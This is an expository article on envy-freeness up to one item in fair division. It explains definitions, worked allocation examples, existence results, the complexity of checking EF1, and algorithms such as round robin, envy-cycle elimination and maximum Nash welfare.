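# Envy-freeness up to one item: dividing indivisible things fairly, and doing so while learning what people want

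## The problem: dividing things that cannot be split

Envy-freeness up to one item (EF1) is a fairness standard for dividing things that cannot be split, such as houses, paintings or seats on a university course. Under EF1, one person may envy another only if removing a single item from the other's share would end the envy. The standard belongs to fair division, a field of mathematics and economics that grew out of work by Hugo Steinhaus and other Polish mathematicians in the 1940s. Most of the classic work dealt with things like cake or land, which people can split at any point. Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have turned to indivisible things, and some of the methods are in practical use. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), mentions Course Match, which assigns course places at the Wharton business school, and Spliddit,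 a website for dividing goods, rent and taxi fares.

EF1 is a fallback from envy-freeness, an older and stricter standard. Seeing where envy-freeness fails makes it easier to understand why anyone would accept a weaker one.

### Agents, items and envy

The model has n agents, the people or organizations receiving things, and m items. A bundle is any set of items, including the empty set. An allocation divides all the items into bundles, one for each agent. For example, Ana might get a piano and a lamp, and Ben a car.

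Each agent i has a valuation $v_i$, a function that gives the agent's value for every bundle. A valuation is monotone if adding items to a bundle never lowers its value. For example, if Ana values the piano at 10, she values the piano and the lamp together at 10 or more. A valuation is additive if a bundle is worth the sum of its items, so a piano worth 10 and a lamp worth 3 are worth 13 together. If each shoe of a pair is worth nothing alone and the pair is worth 20, the valuation is monotone but not additive. Most of the results below assume additive valuations, mainly because one number per item is then enough to describe what a person wants.

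Write $A_i$ for the bundle that agent i receives. Agent i envies agent j when

$$v_i(A_j) > v_i(A_i).$$

Both sides of the inequality use agent i's valuation. Ana values both her own bundle and Ben's, and Ben's valuations don't affect whether she envies him. The definition therefore doesn't require comparing how happy a piano would make Ana with how happy it would make Ben, a kind of comparison economists have long distrusted. Multiplying all of Ana's values by a thousand doesn't change whom she envies. The word "envy" is also narrower here than in ordinary speech, because it doesn't imply resentment.

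An allocation is envy-free (EF) if no agent envies another. It is proportional if every agent values their own bundle at 1/n or more of what they think the whole collection is worth. And it is Pareto efficient if no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Amanatidis and colleagues use an instance with three agents and four items to tell the first two apart, and it serves for the third as well:

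| | Item a | Item b | Item c | Item d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

If agent 1 gets b and c, agent 2 gets d and agent 3 gets a, nobody envies anybody. Agent 1 values its own bundle at 12 and the others at 8 and 10. Agents 2 and 3 value each of the three bundles at 10.

Now suppose agent 1 gets a, agent 2 gets b and c, and agent 3 gets d. Each agent values their own bundle at exactly 10, a third of their total, so the allocation is proportional. But agent 1 values agent 2's pair at 12 and therefore envies agent 2, so a proportional allocation need not be envy-free. With additive valuations, however, every envy-free allocation is proportional. If agent i envies nobody, then none of the n bundles is worth more than $v_i(A_i)$ to agent i. Together the bundles make up the whole collection,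 so $v_i(A_i)$ must be at least 1/n of the total.

Efficiency can conflict with both. If the items in the envy-free allocation are rearranged so that agent 1 has a and b, agent 2 keeps d, and agent 3 has c, agent 1's value rises from 12 to 16 while the other two stay at 10. The envy-free allocation was therefore not Pareto efficient. But agent 2 values agent 1's new bundle at 15 and so envies agent 1. The only other envy-free allocation swaps the single items of agents 2 and 3, and the rearranged allocation is a Pareto improvement on that one too, so no allocation in this instance is both envy-free and efficient.

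### An idea made for things that people can cut

The physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern posed the problem in a 1958 puzzle book, where three people sharing some brandy disagree about which glass has the most in it. Economists usually credit the no-envy criterion to Duncan Foley, who wrote about it in 1967. In a blog post about their research, *No envy*, Heilmann and Wintein trace the idea back to a 1930 article in a Dutch journal by Jan Tinbergen, who later won a Nobel prize in economics. By one account, Tinbergen had asked his doctoral supervisor, the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, what fairness was. Ehrenfest replied, roughly, that a division is fair if neither person wants what the other has.

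Bartkowiak's *Envy free is fair enough* describes Foley's setting as an exchange economy with divisible goods. Envy-freeness is easy to reach there, because dividing every good equally gives everyone an identical bundle and nobody can prefer another's. Economists had to work harder to avoid envy without giving everyone a little of everything, regardless of taste.

A cake with different toppings on each side is harder to divide, because slices of equal weight may not be equally valuable to anyone. Two people can still do it fairly if one cuts the cake into two pieces they value equally and the other picks first, since neither will then prefer the other's piece. Dividing it among three or more people is much more complicated, but an envy-free division always exists, and in 2016 Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie gave a procedure that finds one in a finite number of steps for any number of people.

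### One painting and two heirs

Suppose a single painting goes to one of two heirs, and each values it at 10. The heir who does not get it has a bundle worth 0 and envies the other's, which is worth 10. Neither of the two possible allocations is envy-free, and neither is proportional. Relaxing envy-freeness by some percentage does not help, because 0 is less than any positive fraction of 10. The same problem arises whenever there are fewer items than agents and everyone wants every item, because someone gets nothing.

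The heirs could toss a coin for the painting, or the one who gets it could pay the other. The coin toss is fair beforehand, but one heir still ends up without the painting. Payment requires money, which people may not have or may not want to involve.

It is hard in general to tell whether an envy-free allocation exists, so an allocator cannot easily use one where it exists and fall back on something weaker elsewhere. This is true even for two agents with the same additive valuation $v$. Agent 1 avoids envy only if $v(A_1) \ge v(A_2)$, and agent 2 only if $v(A_2) \ge v(A_1)$, so the two bundles must be worth exactly the same. Finding an envy-free allocation then means splitting the list of item values into two groups with equal sums.

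If two people both value five items at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, an envy-free allocation exists, because 7 + 8 = 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. If the two largest values are 8 and 9 instead, the total is 32, but no group of items adds up to 16, and the closest split is 15 against 17. The two lists look similar, and the obvious way to find out whether either has an equal split is to try the possible splits. With 50 items there are $2^{49}$ of them, more than 500 trillion.

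Computer scientists call this the partition problem, and it is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed split by adding up the two sides, but nobody knows a quick method that decides whether an equal split exists for every list. Such a method would also lead to quick solutions for thousands of other problems that have none so far. Any list of numbers can be treated as the values that two agents with identical preferences give to a set of items, so a quick test for whether an envy-free allocation exists would also test whether an equal split exists. Amanatidis and colleagues credit this argument to a 2004 paper by Lipton, Markakis and colleagues, *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*. The result concerns the worst case, which involves long lists of numbers with many digits. If the values are small whole numbers, a computer can settle the question quickly by building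 a table of the sums it can reach.

### Many items and independent tastes

Both failures depend on people wanting the same things. When tastes differ, Ana and Ben can each get what they like, and with enough items everyone can prefer their own bundle. In 2014 John Dickerson and colleagues made this precise. They drew every agent's value for every item independently at random and asked how many items it takes before an envy-free allocation exists "with high probability", meaning with a probability that tends to 1 as the number of agents grows.

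Dickerson and colleagues found that with n agents, an envy-free allocation is likely once the number of items, m, is of the order of n log n, and that giving each item to whoever values it most will then produce one. The rule needs this many items because, if all values come from the same distribution, each item is equally likely to go to any agent. Handing out items until every agent has one is then like collecting picture cards at random until the set is complete. With 100 agents, it takes about 460 items (100 times the natural logarithm of 100) before one can expect everyone to have something. Dickerson and colleagues also showed that an envy-free allocation is unlikely when m is only slightly larger than n.

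*When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2018) showed that there is no single tipping point in between, because the threshold depends on whether n divides m. If it does, two items per agent are enough.

The method gives every agent the same number of items, r, all of which the agent values close to the maximum of 1. To envy another agent, an agent would have to put a near-maximal value on all r of the other's items, and two agents with independent tastes seldom share that many favourites. When r = 2, two agents do occasionally have the same top two items, so the method first removes some of the contested items from an agent's list of candidates. These results hold in the limit and can be a poor guide to moderate numbers of agents and items. For 1,000 agents with three items each, the error bound in the simplest version of the proof is still far above 1, which makes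 it uninformative.

This can fail when the items cannot be divided equally among the agents. Suppose there are two and a half items per agent, so the most even allocation gives three items to half of the agents and two to the rest. To avoid envy, every agent with two items must value every three-item bundle at no more than 2. Each of these roughly $n^2/4$ conditions will probably hold, but for large n it is overwhelmingly likely that at least one fails. Manurangsi and Suksompong proved that if the remainder is neither very small nor very close to n, envy-free allocations are unlikely even when m is a small constant times n log n / log log n.

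That order of magnitude is also sufficient. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2020), in *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division*, proved that above it, if agents take turns picking their favourite remaining item, the allocation is likely to be envy-free whatever the remainder when m is divided by n. The threshold for random additive values is therefore known up to constants. It is 2n items if n divides m, and of the order of n log n / log log n if m is well away from a multiple of n. Proportionality needs fewer items. In the same paper, they show that a proportional allocation is likely as soon as there are as many items as agents, provided the average value of an item is no more than half the maximum.

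Chores, items that nobody wants, are easier still. *Asymptotic Fair Division* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2025) shows that 2n chores are enough whatever the remainder. An extra good makes its owner more enviable, but an extra chore makes its owner less so, and the allocator can give the leftover chores to agents who were well ahead and don't much mind them.

How far these results apply to actual estates and course lists depends on the randomness assumptions, some of which researchers have loosened. *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items* (2025) proves that even when items come from different distributions, envy-free allocations are still likely with more than five items per agent, if n divides m. Manurangsi (2026), in *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations*, drops the assumption that valuations are additive. Each agent can start from any valuation, and the names of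 the items are then shuffled separately for each agent. For a fixed number of agents, an envy-free allocation exists with probability tending to 1 as the number of items grows, again if n divides m. The theorem is very general, but the bound in its proof is weak. With three agents, the bound on the chance of failure drops below one half only when m has more than 490 digits. Manurangsi did not try to optimise the bound, and the number of items actually needed is probably far lower.

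All of these results assume independence, and that is the assumption that matters most. If two agents share one additive valuation drawn from a continuous distribution, two different bundles have zero chance of being worth exactly the same, so no envy-free allocation exists however many items there are. Heirs who all want the house, or students who all want the same seminar, fall somewhere between that case and the independent one. An allocator who needs a guarantee that holds in every case therefore cannot promise envy-freeness.

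All of this also assumes that the allocator knows how much each person values each item and has all the items at the start. Often neither is true. Someone has to ask the heirs what each thing is worth to them, or guess from their complaints about earlier divisions, and people tire of answering questions about hundreds of items. A food bank receives deliveries throughout the year and has to send each crate somewhere before the food spoils, without knowing what will come next.

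## Checking whether an allocation is EF1

Either way of allocating the single painting is EF1, because removing the painting leaves nothing to envy. Giving one heir two equally good paintings and the other none is not EF1.

### The definition and its origin

An allocation is EF1 if, for every ordered pair of agents (i, j) where $A_j$ is not empty, some item g in $A_j$ satisfies

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}),$$

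where $A_j \setminus \{g\}$ is agent j's bundle without item g. The pairs are ordered because Ana's view of Ben's bundle and Ben's view of Ana's are separate conditions. The item g can change from pair to pair, so two people who envy Ben may each need a different item out of the way. Some statements of the definition, such as the one in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), omit the clause about empty bundles. Taken literally, they would reject any allocation that leaves someone with nothing, because an empty bundle has no item to remove. Nobody intends this, since nobody envies an empty bundle of goods.

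With additive valuations, removing g lowers the bundle's value by exactly $v_i(g)$, so the most useful item to remove is the one that agent i values most. The condition becomes

$$v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i) \le \max_{g \in A_j} v_i(g).$$

In words, i's envy of j is at most the value to i of the best item that j holds.

Lipton and colleagues came close to this in 2004. They measured envy by the difference on the left and proved that some allocation always keeps every agent's envy at or below α, the most that any one item can add to any agent's value for any bundle. The best earlier bound was of the order of $n^{3/2}$ times α. The 2004 bound is weaker than EF1 because α may come from another agent's values. Suppose Ana values two vases at 100 each, Ben values them at 10 each, and Ana gets both. Ben's envy is 20, below α = 100, but the allocation is not EF1, because with one vase removed Ben still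 values Ana's bundle at 10 and his own at 0. The procedure in their proof, envy-cycle elimination, always gives an EF1 allocation, and Amanatidis and colleagues credit them with introducing EF1 implicitly.

Eric Budish stated the criterion, as "envy bounded by a single good", in work on allocating university courses. The journal article appeared in 2011, but the working paper *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008) already contains the definition and an example of what it excludes. Two students divide a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. The first values them at 70, 25, 3 and 2, and the second at 52, 40, 5 and 3. If the first student chooses two items before the second chooses any, they take both diamonds. The second student gets rocks worth 8 to them, while the other bundle is worth 40 to them even without the big diamond, so the allocation fails.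 If the first student instead takes the big diamond and the ugly rock, the second values their own bundle at 45 and the other at 55. Without the big diamond, the other bundle is worth only 3 to them, so this allocation passes.

### A worked check

With additive valuations, the check goes as follows:

1. For each agent i, go through all the items once. Add up i's value for each bundle, and note which item in each bundle i values most.
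2. For every other agent j whose bundle is not empty, subtract the value of that best item from i's value for j's bundle.
3. If the remainder is greater than $v_i(A_i)$ for any pair, the allocation is not EF1. If this happens for no pair, it is.

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide four items, which they value like this:

| | Laptop | Bicycle | Lamp | Chair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
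| Ben | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 100 |

No envy-free allocation exists, because both value the laptop at 60 and everything else together at 40. Whoever doesn't get the laptop will envy the other.

Suppose Ana gets the laptop and the bicycle, and Ben gets the lamp and the chair. Ana values her own bundle at 85 and Ben's at 15, so she has no envy. Ben values his own bundle at 20 and Ana's at 80. The gap of 60 is exactly what the laptop is worth to him, and without it Ana's bundle is worth 20, the same as his. The allocation is EF1, though only just. (It fails EFX, a stricter standard under which envy must vanish whichever item comes out, because a laptop without the bicycle is still worth 60 to Ben.)

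If they swap bundles, the allocation is no longer EF1. Ana then has the lamp and the chair, worth 15 to her, and Ben's bundle without the laptop is the bicycle, which she values at 25. Of the 16 ways to divide the four items, nine are EF1. Ana gets the laptop in five of these and Ben gets it in four.

One easy mistake is to use the wrong person's values. Calculating Ben's envy with Ana's values would make the gap between the two bundles 85 − 15 = 70. This is more than the laptop's 60, so the check would wrongly reject the allocation.

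No one actually loses an item in the EF1 test. *Non-Monotonicity in Fair Division of Graphs* (Hosseini, Pathak and Zhou, 2025) describes the removal as hypothetical. Ana keeps the laptop, and Ben, who values his share at a fifth of the total, still envies her. The test measures the extent of his envy but doesn't reduce it.

EF1, like envy-freeness, does not compare values between people, so we can't conclude from Ana's 85 and Ben's 20 that she is about four times as well off.

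### How much work the check takes

If the values are in a table, a computer can check EF1 easily. The first step reads nm numbers, and the last makes at most n(n − 1) comparisons. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, mention an inheritance on Spliddit with ten siblings and roughly 1,400 items. Checking a division of it takes about 14,000 numbers and at most 90 comparisons. If all the agents have the same valuation, it is enough to check the agent with the least valuable bundle. Everyone else has at least as much, so any bundle that passes for that agent passes for them too.

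Checking takes more work if agents can only say which of two bundles they prefer. The checker then asks agent i to compare $A_i$ with $A_j$ minus its first item, then with $A_j$ minus its second, and so on until i no longer prefers what remains. Each of the m items may require a question to each of the n − 1 agents who don't hold it, so the total is at most (n − 1)m questions. For the ten siblings that is 12,600, far more than a family would answer.

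For two agents the total is m questions, which is close to the minimum. Lin and colleagues proved that any deterministic procedure needs at least m − 2 questions in the worst case, even when the agents have identical additive valuations, because a small change in one item's value can change whether the allocation is EF1. Suppose one agent holds a single item worth 2.875 and the other holds four items worth 1 each. Removing any of the four leaves 3, so the allocation fails. If one of the four were worth 1.125 and the other three slightly less, with the total still 4, removing that item would leave 2.875 and the allocation would pass. Each answer pins down one combination of the four values. With too few answers, the values can always be shifted from the first case to the second without changing any answer, so the procedure can't distinguish the two cases. Finding some EF1 allocation can take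 far fewer questions than checking a given one, because the allocator can choose an allocation that is easy to verify.

This count assumes that agents can say when two bundles are equally good. *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* (2026) shows that if they must always name one, and may name either when they are indifferent, no deterministic procedure can decide whether a given allocation is EF1, however many questions it uses. This happens in the Ana and Ben example, where the verdict depends on whether Ben thinks the lamp and chair together are at least as good as the bicycle. He values the pair at 20 and the bicycle at 20. If he names the bicycle, he gives the same answer as he would if the bicycle were worth 20.5 to him, in which case the allocation would not be EF1. He can break every related tie the same way, so further questions don't help. The paper instead builds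 the allocation itself and, along the way, records one item in each bundle whose removal ends everybody's envy of that bundle.

Budgets make the check hard even when all the numbers are known, because the checker has to consider subsets of the other bundle as well as the whole bundle, and there can be an enormous number of subsets. *Computing EF1 Allocations under Budget Constraints in Polynomial Time* (2026) proves that the check is then coNP-complete, even with a single agent and a pile of leftover items that goes to charity. A violation is easy to confirm given the offending subset, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm in every case that no violation exists.

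### Chores and mixed items

Removing a chore from somebody else's bundle only makes that bundle more attractive, so for chores the item has to come out of the envious agent's own bundle. Igarashi, Manurangsi and Yoneda, in *Dividing Conflicting Items Fairly* (2025), give the condition that for every pair (i, j), either $A_i$ is empty or some chore c in $A_i$ satisfies

$$v_i(A_i \setminus \{c\}) \ge v_i(A_j),$$

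where the values are now zero or negative. Suppose Ana puts cooking at −6, cleaning at −5 and laundry at −4. If she has to cook and do the laundry while Ben cleans, she has −10 against −5 and envies him. Without the cooking she would have −4, so her envy passes the test.

Many lists contain both kinds of item, and people may disagree about which is which. Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018), in *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*, give the example of coursework, where a mathematical problem is a pleasure for one student and torture for another. Their definition covers all these cases. Agent i's envy of j is acceptable if i does not envy j at all, or if some item o in either bundle satisfies

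$$v_i(A_i \setminus \{o\}) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus \{o\}).$$

The item o is in only one of the two bundles, so removing it changes only one side of the inequality. The envious agent can set aside either a good from the other's bundle or a chore from their own, but not both.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob both value one item, a good, at 2 and three others, chores, at −3 each. Suppose Alice has the good and one chore, worth −1 in total, and Bob has the other two chores, worth −6. Bob envies Alice. Without one of his chores he would have −3, which is still worse than −1, and without the good Alice's bundle would be worth −3, which is still better than −6. The allocation is therefore not EF1. If Alice takes one of Bob's chores, she has −4 and he has −3. She now envies him, but without one of her chores she would have −1, so this allocation is EF1.

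Some items don't fit either category, because their effect depends on what is already in the bundle. Another goalkeeper can be essential for a team with no substitute and a waste of money for one with enough. Hosseini and colleagues study valuations like this, and in one of their examples, taking an item out of a bundle raises the bundle's value from 3 to 4. With such valuations, the checker has to try every removal instead of only looking for the most valuable item.

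### What EF1 implies

Envy-freeness implies EF1. If agent i does not envy agent j, then $v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j)$. With monotone valuations, removing any item g from $A_j$ can't raise its value, so the EF1 condition still holds. For chores and mixed items, the definition directly accepts any pair without envy.

EF1 also implies a relaxed form of proportionality. Conitzer, Freeman and Shah introduced proportionality up to one item (PROP1) in *Fair Public Decision Making* (2016), where the "items" were issues on which a group had to reach decisions. For goods with additive valuations, an allocation is PROP1 if every agent either has a proportional share already or would have one after gaining a single item from someone else's bundle. Writing M for the set of all items, this means that some g outside $A_i$ satisfies

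$$v_i(A_i) + v_i(g) \ge \frac{v_i(M)}{n}.$$

To see that EF1 is enough, let x be agent i's value for the best item outside $A_i$. (If there is no such item, agent i has everything, which is certainly a proportional share.) EF1 says that i's envy of any agent j is at most the value of an item in $A_j$, and no such item is worth more than x. Therefore $v_i(A_j) \le v_i(A_i) + x$ for every other agent j. The same inequality holds for i's own bundle, because x is not negative. Adding up all n inequalities gives

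$$v_i(M) \le n\,(v_i(A_i) + x),$$

and dividing by n gives PROP1. Aziz and colleagues extend the argument to mixed items, where PROP1 also allows an agent to drop a chore instead of gaining a good. In the proof, x becomes the larger of the value of the best item elsewhere and the burden of the agent's own worst chore, or zero if neither would help.

PROP1 does not imply EF1. All 16 allocations of Ana and Ben's four items are PROP1, including the one that gives Ana everything. In that allocation, adding the laptop would raise Ben's value from 0 to 60, above his proportional share of 50. But the allocation is not EF1, because if the laptop were removed from Ana's bundle, the remaining bicycle, lamp and chair would still be worth 40 to Ben, who has nothing.

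Without additivity, EF1 no longer implies PROP1, and a PROP1 allocation may not exist. Liu, Kempe and Micha (2026), in *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback*, give an example with two agents and three items, where both agents value the full set at 1 and anything less at 0. A proportional share is worth ½, so an agent needs at least two items to reach it by gaining one more. Two agents can't both have two of the three items, so every allocation fails PROP1. But if one agent gets two items and the other gets one, both value both bundles at 0, so the allocation is envy-free and therefore EF1.

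## Computing an EF1 allocation when all values are known

Every instance with monotone valuations has an EF1 allocation, and finding one takes little computation. Three procedures cover most needs. Round robin only requires people to pick their favourite remaining item, envy-cycle elimination requires them to compare whole bundles, and maximum Nash welfare requires them to put a number on every item. Of the three, only maximum Nash welfare always gives a Pareto-efficient allocation.

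### Round robin

Agents take turns in a fixed order, each taking the remaining item they value most, until no items are left. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) call this the draft mechanism, as in sports leagues where teams take turns choosing players.

Suppose Ana and Ben take turns picking from the laptop, bicycle, lamp and chair, and Ana goes first. Ana values the items at 60, 25, 10 and 5, and Ben values them at 60, 20, 15 and 5. Ana takes the laptop, Ben the bicycle, Ana the lamp and Ben the chair. Ana values her own bundle at 70 and Ben's at 30, so she doesn't envy him. Ben values his own bundle at 25 and Ana's at 75, but hers is worth only 15 to him without the laptop, so the allocation is EF1.

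To see why this always works, let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be agent i's picks in order and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ agent j's. If i picks before j, item $b_k$ was still available when i chose $a_k$, so $v_i(a_k) \ge v_i(b_k)$ for every k. Agent j has no more items than i, so adding up these inequalities shows that i does not envy j.

If j picks before i, then $b_1$ was gone before i could choose anything. But $b_2$ was still available when i chose $a_1$, $b_3$ was available when i chose $a_2$, and so on. Once $b_1$ is out of j's bundle, every remaining item has a partner in i's bundle that i likes at least as much:

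$$v_i(A_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{k \ge 1} v_i(a_k) \;\ge\; \sum_{k \ge 1} v_i(b_{k+1}) \;=\; v_i(A_j \setminus \{b_1\}).$$

Amanatidis and colleagues point out that the order can change from round to round, provided everyone picks once in each round. If Ben picks first in the second round, he gets the bicycle and the lamp, together worth 35 to him, and Ana gets the laptop and the chair. His envy falls from 50 to 30.

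The proof adds up values item by item, so it needs additivity. Suppose there are two pairs of shoes and four books, and Ben values a complete pair at 20, a single shoe at 0 and each book at 1. Ana wants the shoes and picks first. Ben picks a book each turn, so he ends up with all four, worth 4 to him, and Ana gets both pairs. If we remove one of Ana's shoes, she still has a complete pair, which Ben values at 20, so the allocation isn't EF1.

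Even with additive values, round robin can be wasteful. Suppose Ana and Ben divide a violin and three novels:

| | Violin | Each novel |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 |

If Ana picks first, she takes the violin, Ben takes a novel, Ana takes another, and Ben takes the last. Her bundle is worth 7 to her, and his is worth 4 to him. If Ana had all three novels and Ben had the violin, their bundles would be worth 9 to her and 10 to him. Caragiannis and colleagues attribute this kind of waste to everyone getting nearly the same number of items, which rules out trades of one item for several.

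### Envy-cycle elimination

The procedure that Lipton and colleagues published in 2004 works for any monotone valuations, including Ben's taste in shoes. It hands out the items one at a time, in any order:

1. Draw an arrow from each agent to everyone they envy. The result is called the envy graph.
2. If some agent has no arrow pointing at them, give that agent the next item and return to step 1.
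3. If everyone has an arrow pointing at them, find a circle of envy. Each agent on the circle takes the bundle of the person they envy. Return to step 1.

If every agent is envied by someone, there must be a circle of envy. From any agent, we can move to someone who envies them, then to someone who envies that person, and so on. Because there are only n agents, we must eventually return to one we have already visited.

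In the violin and novels example, suppose Ana gets the violin first. Ben envies her and she doesn't envy him, so he gets the first novel and then the second. Ana now values his two novels at 6 and her violin at 4, while he values her violin at 10 and his novels at 4, so they swap. Neither then envies the other, so the third novel can go to either of them. If Ana gets it, she values her three novels at 9 and Ben values his violin at 10.

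A trade can't hurt anyone, because agents on the circle receive bundles they strictly prefer and everyone else keeps what they had. The trade only changes who owns each bundle, so the collection of other people's bundles is no more attractive to anyone than before.

The trading also has to stop, which Lipton and colleagues proved by counting arrows. An agent outside the circle who envied a bundle still envies it, so their arrow moves to the new owner. An agent on the circle now has a better bundle, so they envy no new bundles and no longer envy the one they took. Each trade therefore removes at least one arrow for every agent on the circle. Giving out an item adds at most n − 1 arrows, because only the recipient's bundle has grown. There can be no more than (n − 1)m trades, and finding a circle takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, so the whole procedure takes on the order of $mn^3$ steps. For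 the ten siblings with 1,400 items, that is about 1.4 million steps, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

The item to remove in the EF1 check is the last one added to the bundle. Suppose item g goes to agent p, who held bundle B. Nobody envied p then, so every agent valued their own bundle at least as highly as B. Agents only gain items or trade up after that, so nobody's bundle gets worse by their own valuation. If the bundle made of B and g still exists at the end, removing g leaves B, which nobody prefers to their own bundle. Removing this one item therefore ends everyone's envy of that bundle, whoever holds it. The same argument applies after each item is allocated, so the allocation is EF1 at every step. This relies on the trades being made on paper, before anyone receives their items.

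The procedure needs no trades when it hands out Ana and Ben's four items in the order of the table. Ana gets the laptop, and Ben then gets the bicycle, the lamp and the chair in turn, because Ana never envies him. Ana ends up with 60 and Ben with 40.

The order of the items matters, and a bad order can produce the same waste as round robin. Suppose the novels come before the violin. The first goes to Ana and the second to Ben. Neither envies the other, so the third novel can go to Ben. Ana now envies Ben and nobody envies her, so she gets the violin. They end up with 7 and 4 again, and since Ana no longer envies Ben, there is no circle that would let them trade.

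### Maximum Nash welfare

The third procedure chooses the allocation that makes the product of everyone's values,

$$v_1(A_1) \times v_2(A_2) \times \dots \times v_n(A_n),$$

as large as possible. This product is called Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in his work on bargaining. Rescaling one agent's values multiplies every product by the same factor, so the best allocation stays the best. Maximizing the sum of values doesn't have this property, and it can violate EF1. Giving Ana the laptop, the bicycle and the chair achieves the largest possible sum, 105, but Ben has only the lamp, worth 15, and Ana's bundle without the laptop is worth 25 to him.

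The website Spliddit adopted maximum Nash welfare in May 2016. A few months earlier, a user who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture among four brothers had asked about a test case in which three people valued five goods equally. The website had given three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Its method at the time guaranteed each person a certain minimum and then maximized the sum of values, but when values are identical the sum is the same however the goods are divided. Maximum Nash welfare instead maximizes the product of values. If each good is worth 1, the product is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for the website's division and 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 when two people get two goods each and the third gets one.

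For Ana and Ben's four items, the largest product is 2,400. It comes from giving either of them the laptop, worth 60, and the other person the other three items, worth 40 in total. Round robin with Ana first gives a product of 1,750.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the resulting allocation is always EF1 and Pareto efficient. When the largest product is positive, the allocation is efficient because any other that made someone better off and nobody worse off would have a larger product.

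For EF1, suppose that agent i still envies agent j after the removal of any single item from j's bundle. Among the items in $A_j$ that i values at all, let g be the one with the smallest ratio $v_j(g)/v_i(g)$. This is the item that costs j the least for each unit of value that i gains. Moving g from j to i increases the product exactly when

$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)} \,\bigl(v_i(A_i) + v_i(g)\bigr) < v_j(A_j).$$

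This inequality follows from two facts. The smallest ratio can't be larger than the ratio for the whole bundle, so

$$\frac{v_j(g)}{v_i(g)} \le \frac{v_j(A_j)}{v_i(A_j)}.$$

And since i still envies j when g is removed, $v_i(A_i) < v_i(A_j) - v_i(g)$, so $v_i(A_i) + v_i(g) < v_i(A_j)$. Multiplying the two gives the inequality. Moving g would therefore increase the product, which is impossible if the product was already at its maximum.

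In the allocation that failed the EF1 check earlier, Ana has the lamp and the chair, worth 15 to her, and Ben has the laptop and the bicycle, worth 80 to him. The product of their values is 1,200. The ratio of Ben's value to Ana's is 60/60 = 1 for the laptop and 20/25 = 0.8 for the bicycle, so the bicycle should move to Ana because its ratio is lower. Ana then has 40 and Ben has 60, and the product doubles to 2,400.

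If there are fewer items than people, the product is always zero, so every allocation maximizes it. The procedure then finds a largest group of people who can all receive something they value, and maximizes the product within that group. Everyone else gets nothing. Suppose someone left out, i, envied a group member j by more than one item. Then j could keep one item that j values, and the rest of j's bundle would still contain an item that i values. Giving that item to i would make the group larger, which is impossible.

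Maximizing the value of the worst-off agent can also violate EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues found that even among EF1 allocations, maximizing either that value or the sum of the agents' values can give an inefficient result. Amanatidis and colleagues report that, among rules that maximize a single score combining the agents' values, only maximizing Nash welfare guarantees both EF1 and efficiency.

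### The cost of combining fairness with efficiency

Maximizing the product is NP-hard, but Caragiannis and colleagues developed a method that solves cases with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds when each person divides 1,000 points among the goods, as users of the website Spliddit do. The average case on Spliddit has about three people.

In theory, even getting close to the maximum is hard. Researchers usually measure closeness by the geometric mean of the values, which for two people is the square root of the product. According to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), guaranteeing more than about 93.5% of the best possible score is NP-hard, and the classic guarantee for additive values is $e^{-1/e}$, or about 69.2%. The first improvement on that figure came in July 2026 with Viswanathan's *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations*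 (2026), which estimates the gain at about $10^{-80}$.

These guarantees don't help much if the goal is EF1. The allocation that leaves Ana with the lamp and the chair scores $\sqrt{1200/2400}$, or 71% of the best possible, so it meets a guarantee of 69.2% even though it is not EF1.

Another idea is to start with an EF1 allocation from round robin and then look for improvements that hurt nobody. Aziz and colleagues point out that such an improvement can still increase envy and break EF1, and that finding one is NP-hard.

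Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, took a different route and used prices. Nobody pays anything, and the prices exist only within the calculation. Write p(S) for the total price of the items in S. Suppose that every agent holds only items that offer them the most value per unit of price, and let $r_i$ be that best ratio for agent i. Then $v_i(A_i) = r_i\,p(A_i)$, and no bundle S is worth more to i than $r_i\,p(S)$. If i's bundle costs at least as much as j's bundle without some item g, it follows that

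$$v_i(A_i) = r_i\,p(A_i) \;\ge\; r_i\,p(A_j \setminus \{g\}) \;\ge\; v_i(A_j \setminus \{g\}),$$

which is the EF1 condition. The allocation is also efficient. If we divide each agent's value by their ratio and add up the results, this allocation reaches the total price of all the items, and no allocation can exceed it. Making one agent better off and nobody worse off would exceed it.

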